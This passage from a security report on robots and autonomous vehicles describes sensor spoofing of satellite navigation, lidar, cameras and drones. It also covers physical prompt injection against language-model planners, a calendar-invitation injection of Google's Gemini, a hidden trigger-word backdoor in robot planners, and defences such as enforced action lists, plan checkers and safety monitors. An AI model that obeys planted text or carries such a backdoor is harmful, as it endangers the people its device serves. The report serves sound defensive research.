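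This access can also carry data out of a device. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) found that a Unitree G1 stayed connected to outside servers and sent them sound, images and details of its movements without the user's explicit consent. Mayoral-Vilches works for a robot security company, which has an interest in such findings, but the report is based on a detailed examination of a real robot.

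### Quick repairs or the power to disable

Cutting the manufacturer off would prevent it from disabling the robots, but would also delay repairs. SharkNinja could protect all its customers at once because the fault was in a service it controlled. The Jeep recall, which relied on owners to act, took two years to reach nearly every car. Robots already often go without repairs, and only about half of the robot flaws in one new database have a confirmed fix.

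Ruter chose to keep the updates, but it is introducing a delay so that it can inspect them before they reach the bus. It could also isolate the Yutong bus from the outside world if necessary, because the bus had only one connection to its critical functions. Ruter warns that both measures will become harder as buses gain driver assistance and autonomy, because their systems will be more closely connected.

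The delivery company could get similar control by running the Director itself and leaving the Image repository to the manufacturer. The company could then decide which robots receive an update and when, but could not alter the software. The manufacturer could release an update but could not install it without the company. This works only if the robots have no other route for updates, such as a service connection that the manufacturer keeps for emergencies. The company would also need staff who can run the Director securely.

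How long the company should hold an update depends on the risk that the update is harmful and the risk of an attack before it is installed. Suppose that one update in 1,000 would disable the fleet, and that a day's trial on 20 robots would catch nine out of ten of these. Holding an update for a day then has a 0.09 per cent chance of preventing a fleet-wide failure. If an attack through the unrepaired flaw would do equal harm, the delay is worthwhile as long as the chance of an attack that day is below 0.09 per cent. A trial is better at finding mistakes than sabotage, though, because malicious software can behave normally until a set date.

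Once attackers are using a flaw, waiting is far riskier, and the delivery company should install the repair at once. It therefore needs an emergency procedure that skips the trial. A dishonest employee of the manufacturer would want to use the same procedure, so the delivery company should decide when to use it.

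## Detecting false sensor readings and unsafe movements

Keys and signatures protect the messages a robot receives from other computers. But a robot also acts on light, movement and radio waves from its surroundings, and almost none of these carry a signature. An attacker who changes what reaches the sensors can mislead a robot without breaking into any computer. Engineers can try to detect false readings, and can also limit the harm a robot does when some go undetected.

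### How to deceive a sensor

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of very weak signals from several satellites. In spoofing, an attacker transmits stronger imitations of these signals, and the receiver locks on to them and reports a false position. Jamming blocks reception of the real signals, so the receiver usually cannot calculate a position.

Spoofing of satellite navigation signals is common outside the laboratory. Inside GNSS's *Galileo Leads the Way in GNSS Spoofing Protection with OSNMA* (2025) describes daily position errors of hundreds of kilometres, particularly around the Baltic, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East. According to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*, the UN's civil aviation agency recorded 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024. A separate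 group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in one month. These figures don't show how many aircraft were deliberately targeted and are a poor guide to the risk in a city far from any conflict.

Lidar works by timing the reflections of its own laser pulses. Pulses from another laser can make it detect objects that aren't there, or swamp the real reflections so that it misses an object that is. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports that ordinary mirrors alone can have both effects.

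Cameras are vulnerable to bright light, projected images and printed patterns that cause a recognition model to misidentify an object. Written signs that a language model treats as instructions are a separate problem. Motion sensors contain tiny parts that shift when the device moves, and sound at certain pitches can shake these parts and produce false readings. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, concludes that attacks on motion sensors are hard to carry out in practice because the attacker has to be close and well aligned, and background noise or shielding can spoil the effect.

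### From the laboratory to products on sale

Many studies test attacks on a single component without the rest of the vehicle. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning against systems that combine sensors. An attack with a high reported success rate may therefore cause one model to fail but not the whole vehicle.

The best test of this on cars used altered traffic signs. Researchers had long known how to make stickers that prevent a recognition model from detecting a stop sign, but they had mostly tested them on academic models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, reproduced three published methods and tested them on four recent car models from best-selling brands. They drove the cars towards altered stop and speed-limit signs in a rooftop car park,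 with three runs for each of 30 combinations of car, sign, method and the model used to design the stickers.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. It missed the sign every time in the other two, both of which involved the same car and the stop sign. Overall, the attacks succeeded 6.67 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. The researchers tested only at 5 miles per hour, in sunshine, and measured what the car displayed to the driver, not whether it would have driven through a junction.

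One likely reason for the low rate is that cars keep signs in memory. Three of the four models still registered a sign that the researchers had shown for one second and then hidden for a minute. A sticker that hides a sign therefore has to work every time the camera might recognise the sign, while a fake sign has to work only once. Suppose the camera has ten independent chances to recognise a sign, and either attack has a 50 per cent chance of success each time. The real sign then has a 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent, chance of staying hidden, while a fake sign has a 99.9 per cent chance of registering. Memory therefore makes fake signs more dangerous, but Wang and colleagues did not test them on the cars.

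Attacks on consumer drones carried over better. Many drones can follow a person, and judge the distance by the size of the box that the tracking software draws around them. If the box shrinks, the drone moves closer. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, printed umbrellas with patterns that made the box shrink, then tested them on three drones that are on sale, with ten flights each:

| Drone | Starting distance | Result |
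|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Came within 9 m, the range of a net gun, in 60% of flights; never came close enough to crash |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Came close enough to crash in 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Came close enough to crash in 80% |

Only one of the patterns worked on these drones. With only ten flights, a result of 60 per cent is compatible with a true rate between about 26 and 88 per cent. Xie and colleagues suspect that the Mini 4 Pro has a check on its tracking that the two lighter drones lack.

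The most realistic lidar spoofing experiment is in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, which Sato, Suzuki and colleagues presented in 2025. Earlier attacks had worked only on stationary or very slow vehicles. Sato and colleagues built roadside equipment that could aim at the lidar of an approaching car from 110 metres away. With the car travelling at 60 km/h, they hid a pedestrian from the detection software at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is roughly its braking distance.

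A person was driving in that test, and the software only analysed the data. When the researchers let software drive, they limited the speed to 5 km/h for a hidden object and 15 km/h for a false one. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. When the attack hid the car, the vehicle crashed into it. When the attack created a false wall, the vehicle stopped and stayed still while the attack lasted. But this vehicle was a development platform running Autoware, an open-source driving system, and not a product on sale.

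Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, which prevents the false wall attack, and some give the pulses a pattern that the sensor can recognise. A modified attack got past this pattern check at long range. At 60 km/h, it hid the pedestrian half the time between 20 and 30 metres, but this result is hard to interpret because the software missed the pedestrian about as often at that distance without an attack.

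Attacks that worked in the laboratory therefore also worked well against cheap drones that follow a person by camera, but poorly against sign recognition in cars. None of these researchers tested a robotaxi or a pavement delivery robot, so it remains an open question whether the attacks would work on either. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that robotaxi companies such as Waymo may have their own countermeasures.

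### When one source dominates

Combining sensors is the usual defence, because false readings from one don't affect the others. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) showed how this defence can fail. They examined positioning software from Baidu's Apollo driving system, which combines satellite positions, motion sensors and lidar readings matched to a map. For each moment in a recorded drive, they calculated the largest error that satellite spoofing could cause if it started then. In 71 per cent of cases the error was under 50 centimetres, too little to take a car off the road, but in a few it grew exponentially to more than two metres. In those few cases, the software came to rely mainly on the false satellite position and rejected the correct readings from the other sensors.

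The cause is in how the software weighs its sources. It uses a Kalman filter, which keeps an estimate of the position and of how uncertain that estimate is. In one dimension, if the estimate has variance P and a new reading has variance R, the filter moves the estimate towards the reading by this fraction of the difference between them:

K = P ÷ (P + R)

Before that, a common test discards the reading as an outlier if the squared difference divided by (P + R) is more than 3.841. A filter that is unsure of its estimate therefore accepts larger differences and also moves further towards them. The table applies this to the invented delivery robot, assuming that satellite readings have a standard deviation of 20 centimetres:

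| | Estimate is fairly certain | Estimate is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the estimate | 0.10 m | 0.60 m |
| Weight given to the satellite reading | 20% | 90% |
| Largest difference accepted | 0.44 m | 1.24 m |
| Largest error from one false reading | 0.09 m | 1.12 m |

If the robot passes a long blank wall, where lidar is hard to match to a map, its position estimate becomes uncertain, and one false satellite reading can shift it by 1.12 metres. The filter's calculated uncertainty then falls, because the false reading appears good. When the lidar recovers, it gives the correct position with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, but the filter now discards any lidar reading more than 42 centimetres from its estimate, so it discards the correct one.

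Shen and colleagues designed an attack that waits for such moments. They tested it on sensor data from six recorded drives, allowing up to two minutes for each attack. With the best settings for each drive, the attack would have taken the car off the road in at least 97 per cent of attempts and into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3 per cent. When they had to find the settings beforehand, the average rates fell to 84.2 and 80.7 per cent. The attacker would also need to follow the car and track its position precisely. The rates apply to 2020 software, but the weakness can affect any filter that works this way.

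Engineers can limit how much weight the filter gives each sensor and set an alarm for when it keeps rejecting one of them. The limit also slows the correction of errors that no attacker caused. After a long underpass, for example, the satellite position may be the only accurate one, but the limit would keep the filter from relying on it fully.

### Checking the readings

Authenticated satellite signals help receivers detect some spoofing. Since July 2025, Europe's Galileo satellites have sent a digital signature with their navigation data through a service called OSNMA. A compatible receiver can check that the data came from Galileo and that nobody has altered them. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) reports that since December 2025, newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have needed a tachograph (a device that records driving times) with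 this function. One company has also built the function into a chip for small devices such as asset trackers, so it need not be too expensive for a delivery robot.

However, a receiver calculates its position from the signals' arrival times, which the signature doesn't authenticate. An attacker may still be able to shift the calculated position by rebroadcasting genuine signals with a delay. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) rules out safety-critical uses unless a certified or otherwise approved system complements the service. Later Galileo services should authenticate the ranging signal too, but authentication doesn't prevent jamming.

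Cross-checks between sensors can detect attacks that match no known signature. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) falsified lidar-based positions even in cities and indoors, where the many distinctive shapes usually make this difficult. They also built a defence that compares the movement implied by the lidar data with the movement recorded by the motion sensors. If the lidar data imply that the robot slid sideways but the accelerometers recorded no such movement, one of them is wrong. They report that the defence detected the spoofing accurately and reduced the position error.

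Such comparisons work best over short periods, because small errors in motion sensors add up. When only two sensors disagree, the robot may not be able to tell which is wrong. An attacker might also deceive both. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a survey of humanoid-robot security, found that researchers typically test sensor defences against one type of attack at a time, so there is little evidence about coordinated attacks.

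Physical plausibility tests reject readings that break known limits. For example, a robot with a top speed of 1.5 metres a second can't have moved 30 metres in the past second, and a solid object should block the lidar's view of whatever is behind it. Sato and colleagues think software could easily recognise the random scatter of points that their removal attack leaves in lidar data. But recognising the attack doesn't reveal a pedestrian it has hidden. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) proposes rebuilding the scene from the lidar's fuller raw signal, because the final points are almost random noise.

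An attacker can get past plausibility tests by changing sensor readings slowly. If the robot's apparent position shifts by 10 centimetres a second, each change looks like ordinary error, but after 20 seconds the robot is two metres out and may be in the road. Stricter tests cause more false alarms. Xie and colleagues tried one consistency check on four tracking models, and it raised alarms in an average of 3.7 per cent of normal cases, but in 66.3 per cent of cases with an ordinary umbrella. An attack designed to evade the check raised alarms in only 52.4 per cent of cases, so a threshold that tolerated ordinary umbrellas would let many attacks through.

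Maps provide a reference that someone on the street can't easily change. The robot should reject a satellite position in the middle of a river, and it should obey a stop sign on the map even if the camera misses it. But lidar positioning often depends on matching readings to a map, and false readings can corrupt the match. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes tests on ground vehicles in which false lidar readings caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical traffic lane, in three popular positioning methods. Maps also go out of date, so the robot should use its map only to add obstacles, never to dismiss them. Otherwise, it may treat new scaffolding as a false reading.

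### The Simplex design

Since some false readings will pass every check, the robot also needs a limit on its movements. The Simplex design provides one by dividing control among three parts:

- A complex controller normally drives the robot, using learned models, maps and a route planner.
- A simple controller can only bring the robot to a safe state. It is small enough for engineers to test thoroughly.
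- A safety monitor checks the complex controller's commands before they reach the motors.

The monitor calculates whether the simple controller could still reach a safe state if the robot carried out a command until the next check. If so, the monitor lets the command through, even if the command isn't sensible. Otherwise, it hands control to the simple controller while a safe state is still reachable. The barriers discussed earlier are necessary here because an attacker who can rewrite the monitor can remove this limit on commands.

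If the safe state is to be stationary before hitting anything, the monitor has to switch at this distance from an obstacle:

d = vt + v² ÷ 2a

Here *v* is the speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes act, and *a* is the rate of braking. The first term is the distance that the robot covers during the delay, and the second is its braking distance. For a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 1.5 m/s²:

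d = 1.5 × 0.3 + 1.5² ÷ (2 × 1.5) = 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.2 metres

The monitor needs a margin for measurement errors and for the distance that the robot covers between checks. At ten checks a second, that distance is another 15 centimetres. The result is also very sensitive to the conditions:

| Situation | Speed | Delay | Braking | Switching distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on dry pavement | 1.5 m/s | 0.3 s | 1.5 m/s² | 1.2 m |
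| The same robot at half speed | 0.75 m/s | 0.3 s | 1.5 m/s² | 0.41 m |
| Robot on wet leaves, with half the braking | 1.5 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.75 m/s² | 1.95 m |
| Car at 60 km/h | 16.7 m/s | 0.3 s | 6.9 m/s² | 25 m |

The formula assumes the obstacle is standing still. The robot takes 1.3 seconds to stop, and someone walking towards it at 1.5 metres a second covers 1.95 metres in that time, so the monitor would have to switch at 3.15 metres.

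The last row also helps to interpret the lidar experiment, because Sato and colleagues' braking distance of 20 metres leaves out the delay. If the software first detects a pedestrian at 20 metres, a car with a delay of 0.3 seconds will still be travelling at about 30 km/h when it reaches them. A monitor can't prevent this collision if it detects the pedestrian too late.

Simplex doesn't need to recognise a particular attack, so it is useful against new ones. But Zhang and colleagues conclude that runtime checks on control software work best against large or persistent deviations, and less well against subtle ones. A robot that drifts gradually onto the wrong path may never come close enough to an obstacle for the monitor to act.

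### A monitor with the same false data

The most serious weakness of a safety monitor is that it may rely on the same sensor the attacker has spoofed. If false lidar readings hide a pram, both the complex controller and the monitor will treat the path as clear. The monitor also needs the robot's correct speed. If false motion readings give it a speed of 0.75 metres a second instead of 1.5, it will not trigger a stop until the obstacle is 41 centimetres away, although the robot needs 1.2 metres to stop.

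The monitor should therefore have at least one obstacle sensor of its own, which should be of a different kind and connected directly to it. This is easier for a slow robot than for a car. A short-range ultrasonic sensor could cover the 1.2 metres, while a car at 60 km/h would need something that works reliably beyond 25 metres. Measuring speed from the wheels as well as from motion sensors would also help. Extra sensors don't solve the problem completely, because soft clothing reflects ultrasound poorly and researchers have found ways to deceive ultrasonic sensors too.

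If the sensors disagree, the monitor should act on the shortest distance that any of them reports. An attacker then has to falsify every sensor's reading to cause a collision, but only one to stop the robot.

### Stops that attackers cause on purpose

The false wall in Sato and colleagues' experiment stopped the vehicle because the vehicle's data indicated something in front of it. A Simplex monitor would have stopped it too. Someone could use the same method to hold a delivery robot still while stealing from it, or to block a pavement with several robots.

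Frequent false stops could also overwhelm the control room. If every robot had one false stop an hour, and an operator took 90 seconds to clear each, the company would need 50 operators just to clear them, ten more than it has.

Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce false stops but cause more collisions. A better approach is for the robot to respond in stages, first slowing down, then comparing its sensors and looking at the obstacle from a slightly different angle. If only one sensor still reports an obstacle, the robot can creep forward slowly enough that touching something would do no harm. With a bumper that gives way by 5 centimetres, and the same delay and braking as before, the formula gives a maximum speed of about 0.14 metres a second. The robot would take seven seconds to cover a metre, but it could get through a false wall without an operator. On a crowded pavement or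 near a small child, it should still wait for an operator.

The fleet server can also look for patterns. One unexplained stop is probably a sensor fault, but ten at the same corner in an afternoon suggest an attack or a badly placed mirror, and the company can route robots around that corner.

### Where stopping is dangerous

Stopping is a safe state only in some places. The simple controller needs a suitable one for each setting, and must be able to reach it without the sensor that has become unreliable:

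| Setting | Reasonable safe state | What the device still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a pavement | Stop at the side | Wheel sensors and a short-range obstacle sensor |
| Robot on a crossing | Continue slowly to the nearest kerb, then stop | The same, plus a stored direction to the kerb |
| Drone in the air | Land somewhere clear | Height, balance and a view of the ground |
| Car on a motorway | Leave the traffic lanes, then stop | Lane position and a view of traffic behind |

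Flight is the hardest case because an aircraft must control its movement until it lands. Iowa Public Radio's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026) reports that a medical evacuation plane crashed into mountains in New Mexico at night after a military jamming exercise knocked out its GPS. That sequence alone doesn't establish that the jamming caused the crash, but it illustrates the problem, since a plane that loses its position over mountains can't stop to work out where it is.

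Drones commonly fall back on returning to their starting point, but this is also a poor choice if a drone finds its way back by satellite, because a false position could send it somewhere else. A drone that can't trust its satellite receiver should use its other sensors to land, unless it is above a crowd or a road. It therefore needs more than one fallback. Aircraft operators also need to know where interference occurs so that they can prepare for it. *Boeing’s Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-phase response to radio interference with satellite navigation, in which a monitoring tool logs the symptoms and the aircraft's location.

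On a motorway, a car that brakes to a halt in its lane may be hit from behind. A car travelling at 25 metres a second (90 km/h) and braking gently at 2 m/s² takes 12.5 seconds and 156 metres to stop. While braking, it has to stay in its lane or move safely to the hard shoulder, so it still needs good positioning and a view of the traffic. Emergency braking for a false obstacle would stop the car sooner but would be more dangerous.

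The best time to deal with the problem is before the delivery robot leaves the kerb. An eight-metre crossing takes 5.3 seconds at full speed. With wheel sensors accurate to 2 per cent, the robot would misjudge the distance by only about 16 centimetres even if it lost its satellite position and lidar map-matching on the way. The monitor should let the robot start only if its separate obstacle sensor is working and it could finish the crossing without satellite positioning or map-matching. Where a road is too wide for this and has no island in the middle, the company should choose another route.

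## Limiting devices that take instructions through language models

If a robot's software treats writing in front of the camera as an order, a false instruction on a sheet of paper can make the robot do the wrong thing even when its sensors are accurate. The risk has grown because many robots and home assistants now use language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, to decide what to do next.

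### Why outside text can pass for an order

Older planning software searches through actions that engineers have described by hand. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) explains that a language model can plan without these descriptions. It also lets people give orders in ordinary speech. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a spoken request to bring an apple to a cutting board and cut it. The model turns this into a plan: find the apple, put it on the board, find the knife, pick it up, cut the apple. Other software then carries out each step. A home assistant works similarly, but its steps are calls to other programs, such as a calendar or the heating controls.

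The model receives the manufacturer's standing instructions, the owner's request and any text from emails or camera images together, and produces a likely continuation. Developers can label the parts and train the model to favour the owner's words, but this only makes the right response more likely. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending a database its command and the outsider's input separately, but language models have no equally strict separation.

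Speech can cause the same confusion. In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested driving systems that plan a car's path from images and text. Using recorded drives, they altered the models' text input by adding spoken commands, ambiguous cabin conversation and deliberate attacks. They concluded that such systems are still highly vulnerable to corrupted instructions.

Ignoring all outside text would prevent this, but a delivery robot may need to read house numbers and signs about closed pavements.

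### Notes in a robot's view

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, measured how often a printed note could change a robot arm's plan for sorting plastic fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. They photographed a real workspace with a note on the table, then gave each photograph to three models with a command to put a fruit in the blue basket. They tested 20 misleading notes and a harmless one, with three table layouts and three versions of the command, and ran each combination ten times on each model, for a total of 5,670 trials. The study tested only the plans, so the arm never moved.

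| Model | Explanation mentions the note | Plan follows the note, if mentioned | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

Multiplying the first two percentages gives the third, because nearly every successful attack came with an explanation that mentioned the note. Qwen therefore did better both because its explanations mentioned the note less often and because it obeyed less often when they did. However, the models wrote their explanations after naming the basket, so the explanations may not show how they chose it.

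Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes that claimed the authority of an operator, a computer system or a safety rule succeeded in 57 to 80 per cent of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command, but in no more than 13 per cent with Qwen. In effect, the models accepted a claim of identity without authentication. More detailed commands did not help. Notes that changed the sorting rule never worked when the command contained no rule, but when the command included one, they succeeded in 20 per cent of trials with GPT-4o and 38 per cent with Gemini.

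All three models are well behind the best available in late 2026, and the thousands of trials reused the same 20 misleading notes, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a new robot would behave. The large difference between models under identical conditions is more useful, because it means a manufacturer has to test the model it plans to use.

Ling, Hu and colleagues also tested a moving machine in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (2026). They began with ten older models in two simulators, one of a city and one of indoor spaces. The models answered questions, planned tasks and chose directions while printed text was in view. Most attack success rates were above 70 per cent, but the rate for Claude 3.5 Haiku never exceeded 35 per cent.

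Ling and colleagues then used a small ground vehicle that sent camera images to a server, where a model chose its movements. Printed text misled the six models they tried in 80–98 per cent of trials. In a separate test, the success rate fell from 81–99 per cent at one metre to 5–36 per cent at five metres, but distance is weak protection for a robot that drives towards the text. They counted an attack as successful if a chosen word appeared in the model's output, so they would also have counted a reply that quoted the text while rejecting it.

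In both studies the wrongly trusted input was printed text that anyone could have put there.

### An invitation that opened the windows

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, demonstrated prompt injection against Google's Gemini assistant, which people were already using at home. They sent their own accounts calendar invitations with false instructions in the titles. When the user asked about upcoming events, the assistant retrieved the title. Later in the same conversation, it opened the windows, turned on the boiler or switched on the lights.

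The system wrongly trusted the title of the invitation. The attacker needed only the victim's email address, as long as the victim's calendar accepted the invitation. Google had already prevented the calendar program from calling the home controls directly. But the calendar program's output went to the central model, which had permission to use those controls. The central model connected the calendar program to the home controls, much as the Jeep's radio connected the car's networks.

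These demonstrations show that the attack was possible, but not how often it would work. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis, points out that the false instruction takes effect only if the assistant retrieves the event, which isn't guaranteed.

Nassi and colleagues reported the problem to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In June, the company said it had added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. It also said it had tested these measures internally and introduced them for all users before the findings became public.

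Nassi and colleagues adapted the carmakers' risk-assessment standard, ISO/SAE 21434, and estimated that a suitable set of defences would reduce the worst risks from critical to medium. This estimate is a judgement about how hard an attack would become. With the defences, their six scores, each from 0 to 3, average 1.17, just below their limit of 1.2 for an "unlikely" attack. If an attacker could prepare in under a month instead of several, the average would be 1.33, and the risk of someone opening the windows would rise from medium to high.

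### A trigger planted in the planning model

An attacker using prompt injection needs only a way to put text where the model will read it, not access to the model itself. To use a planted trigger, the attacker must first interfere with the model's training and later get a particular word into a request.

Al Nahian and colleagues at Binghamton University built such a trigger to study the danger. Many robots send their requests to a large shared model on a server. A manufacturer can adapt that model to its robot by training a small set of numbers, called a soft prompt, that goes in front of each request. The researchers assumed that an attacker could supply the data for this training or tamper with it, but couldn't alter the shared model or the robot's hardware. The attacker makes the planner associate a rare word with a harmful plan. Without that word, the robot behaves normally.

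The researchers tried this on seven openly available models. When a trigger word was present, the plans contained between 97.3 and 100 per cent of the intended harmful steps. When it was absent, at least 99.4 per cent of plans contained none. In simulated household tasks, the altered planners did slightly better on average than unaltered ones, so ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the problem. Trying random unusual words would rarely reveal it either, because words other than the trigger set off the harmful plan in no more than 2.5 per cent of cases. The researchers also ran a harmful plan on a real robot arm, which used a toy knife on a toy hand.

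In this case, the wrongly trusted input was the training data or the finished soft prompt. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, considers the attack practical because many robotics companies don't train their own models and may use one from a third party (quoted in Van Wonderen, 2026, *How AI can hijack robots to attack users*). Signed updates would not stop the attack, because the manufacturer itself would sign the altered planner. The study covered only household tasks and fairly small models, and it doesn't show that any robot on sale contains such a trigger.

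### Lists of permitted actions

The simplest defence is to give the device a fixed list of actions and have conventional software reject everything else. If the delivery robot's list has no action for switching off obstacle detection, neither a note nor a planted trigger can make the planner switch it off.

Software outside the model has to enforce the list, because inside the prompt it is just more text. The instructions that Ling and colleagues gave the vehicle's model included a list of six permitted actions, such as stopping and turning left, but the attacks still worked. Even an enforced list would permit a right turn whether the owner or a stranger wanted it, so the software should also limit the details of each action. For example, the delivery robot's "go to" action could accept only an address from a current order.

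Like the gateway's list of messages, a strict list can block legitimate instructions, such as a customer's request to wait beside a neighbour's door. None of these studies measured an enforced list on its own, so the argument for using one is the same reasoning that supports other authorisation checks.

### Checking the plan before it runs

A harmful plan can consist entirely of permitted actions. Engineers have long checked robots against rules written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time, such as "never enter the road before the crossing is clear". *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) applied this approach to plans from language models, but someone had to write the precise rules in advance.

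Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, automated part of this work in a system called RoboGuard:

1. The designer writes general rules, such as not harming anyone and avoiding hazardous areas.
2. A separate language model converts them into precise rules for the robot's current surroundings, using a map of nearby places and objects. It never receives the user's words.
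3. Conventional software checks the plan against the precise rules and replaces it if it breaks one.

The researchers proved mathematically that the result of the third step always obeys the precise rules. Failures therefore come from the second step, for example when the model fails to identify a hammer as a possible weapon.

Researchers tested RoboGuard against jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get around a model's training to refuse harmful tasks. In simulation, the most effective attack produced unsafe behaviour in 92.3 per cent of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3 per cent with it. Attackers who adapted to RoboGuard succeeded in 2.5 per cent of trials when they could see only its inputs and outputs, and in 5.2 per cent when they could also see its internal state. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests.

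It also allowed every safe task, but the researchers tested only ten. A system that refused one safe task in twenty would still have a 60 per cent chance of allowing all ten, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

This is good evidence that the defense works against malicious users, but weaker evidence that it works against notes placed in the robot's view. The model that writes the precise rules never receives the user's words, but it receives the map the robot builds with its sensors. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly compromised map would cause safety failures. If the map included the wording of signs, a false instruction on a sign could reach the model that writes the rules. The map should therefore record where a sign is without copying its text.

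In *PROTEA*, the Binghamton researchers Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) propose using a second language model to judge each step of a plan, given the steps before it and the changes they made. This check doesn't need rules written by experts. In one example, a robot puts medicine in a box and later throws away the box. The second step looks harmless unless the judge keeps track of the medicine. PROTEA also leaves out objects that the plan doesn't use, so that the judge has less to process.

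To test it, the researchers inserted harmful steps into ordinary household plans, sometimes with five or more harmless steps between them. They compared PROTEA with a simpler check in which the judge saw the whole plan at once. Three of the six models gave these results:

| Judge | Harmful plans caught, whole plan | Alarms that were correct, whole plan | Harmful plans caught, PROTEA | Alarms that were correct, PROTEA |
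|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

With these models, PROTEA caught at most 0.1 percentage points more harmful plans than the simpler check, and it raised more false alarms. The judges flagged harmless steps such as walking towards a bin or throwing away clean towels. PROTEA was more useful with the other three models, which had caught only 51 to 79 per cent of harmful plans when shown the whole plan. All six models did worst on plans that disposed of something important, such as keys or a phone.

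The false alarms could take up a lot of operators' time. If harmful and harmless plans were equally common in the test, Grok's results would imply false alarms on about 7 per cent of harmless plans with the simpler check and 43 per cent with PROTEA. If the delivery company made 10,000 deliveries a day and an operator needed 90 seconds to clear each alarm, the simpler check would take up about 18 hours of operators' time a day, and PROTEA about 107.

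The results also don't show how PROTEA would perform against an attacker who adapts to it, because Altaweel and colleagues tested a fixed set of plans. They also didn't test it on plans from their own altered planner. PROTEA has one advantage there because its judge receives the plan and not the original request, so a trigger word in the request would not normally reach the judge.

### Keeping outside text away from decisions

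Samarakoon and colleagues also tested three defences against the same notes. These were the remaining success rates:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text in the image | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second check by the same model | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Covering all text in the image | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the defences made the models worse at sorting when the note was harmless, but the task didn't require reading. Ling and colleagues found that covering all text gave the best protection but also hid useful signs. Covering only suspicious keywords left more signs visible but let more attacks through, because a false instruction doesn't have to contain those words.

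The zeros also do not show that covering text is a complete defence. Samarakoon and colleagues did not try notes designed to evade detection, and the planning model might still be able to read writing that the text-detection program misses.

Combining defences may also help less than their separate results would imply. With GPT-4o, the second check let through about 15 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If it worked equally well on attacks that got past the instruction, only 1 per cent of attacks would succeed. But both defences had trouble with notes that claimed authority, so the combined rate would probably be higher.

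A delivery robot can still use some information from signs if a separate program reads them. Like the camera software in the rebuilt helicopter, this program could be limited to passing the planner a few kinds of fact in a fixed form, such as "pavement closed" and a location. A false sign might still send the robot on a detour, but it couldn't give the planner a new delivery address.

Nassi and colleagues suggest running a request twice, with and without the outside text, and checking with the user when the two runs lead to different actions. This roughly doubles the computation. The device would also have to check with the user whenever outside text legitimately changes what it should do.

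### Asking a person

Google's confirmations follow the principle that a device shouldn't take a consequential action until a person agrees. Nassi and colleagues recommend asking the user to confirm any action that involves outside data. They also suggest a countdown with a cancel button, but left it out of their risk estimate because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack.

Conventional software should write the confirmation question, based on the action the device is about to take. If the misled model wrote it, the question might describe opening a window as checking the weather. Nassi and colleagues did not measure how many attacks confirmations stop, and Google's tests were internal. Confirmations work only if people read the question instead of approving the action out of habit.

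### One delivery through the checks

Suppose robot 1204 is taking dinner to 12 Mill Street, and the customer has added a note that the entrance is on the left. The planner produces four steps: go to the address, use the left entrance, wait, and open the lid when the customer enters a code. When the robot arrives, its camera picks up a paper sign on the gate with a false instruction to take the food to a yard across the street and open the lid there. The planner accepts the instruction and changes the plan.

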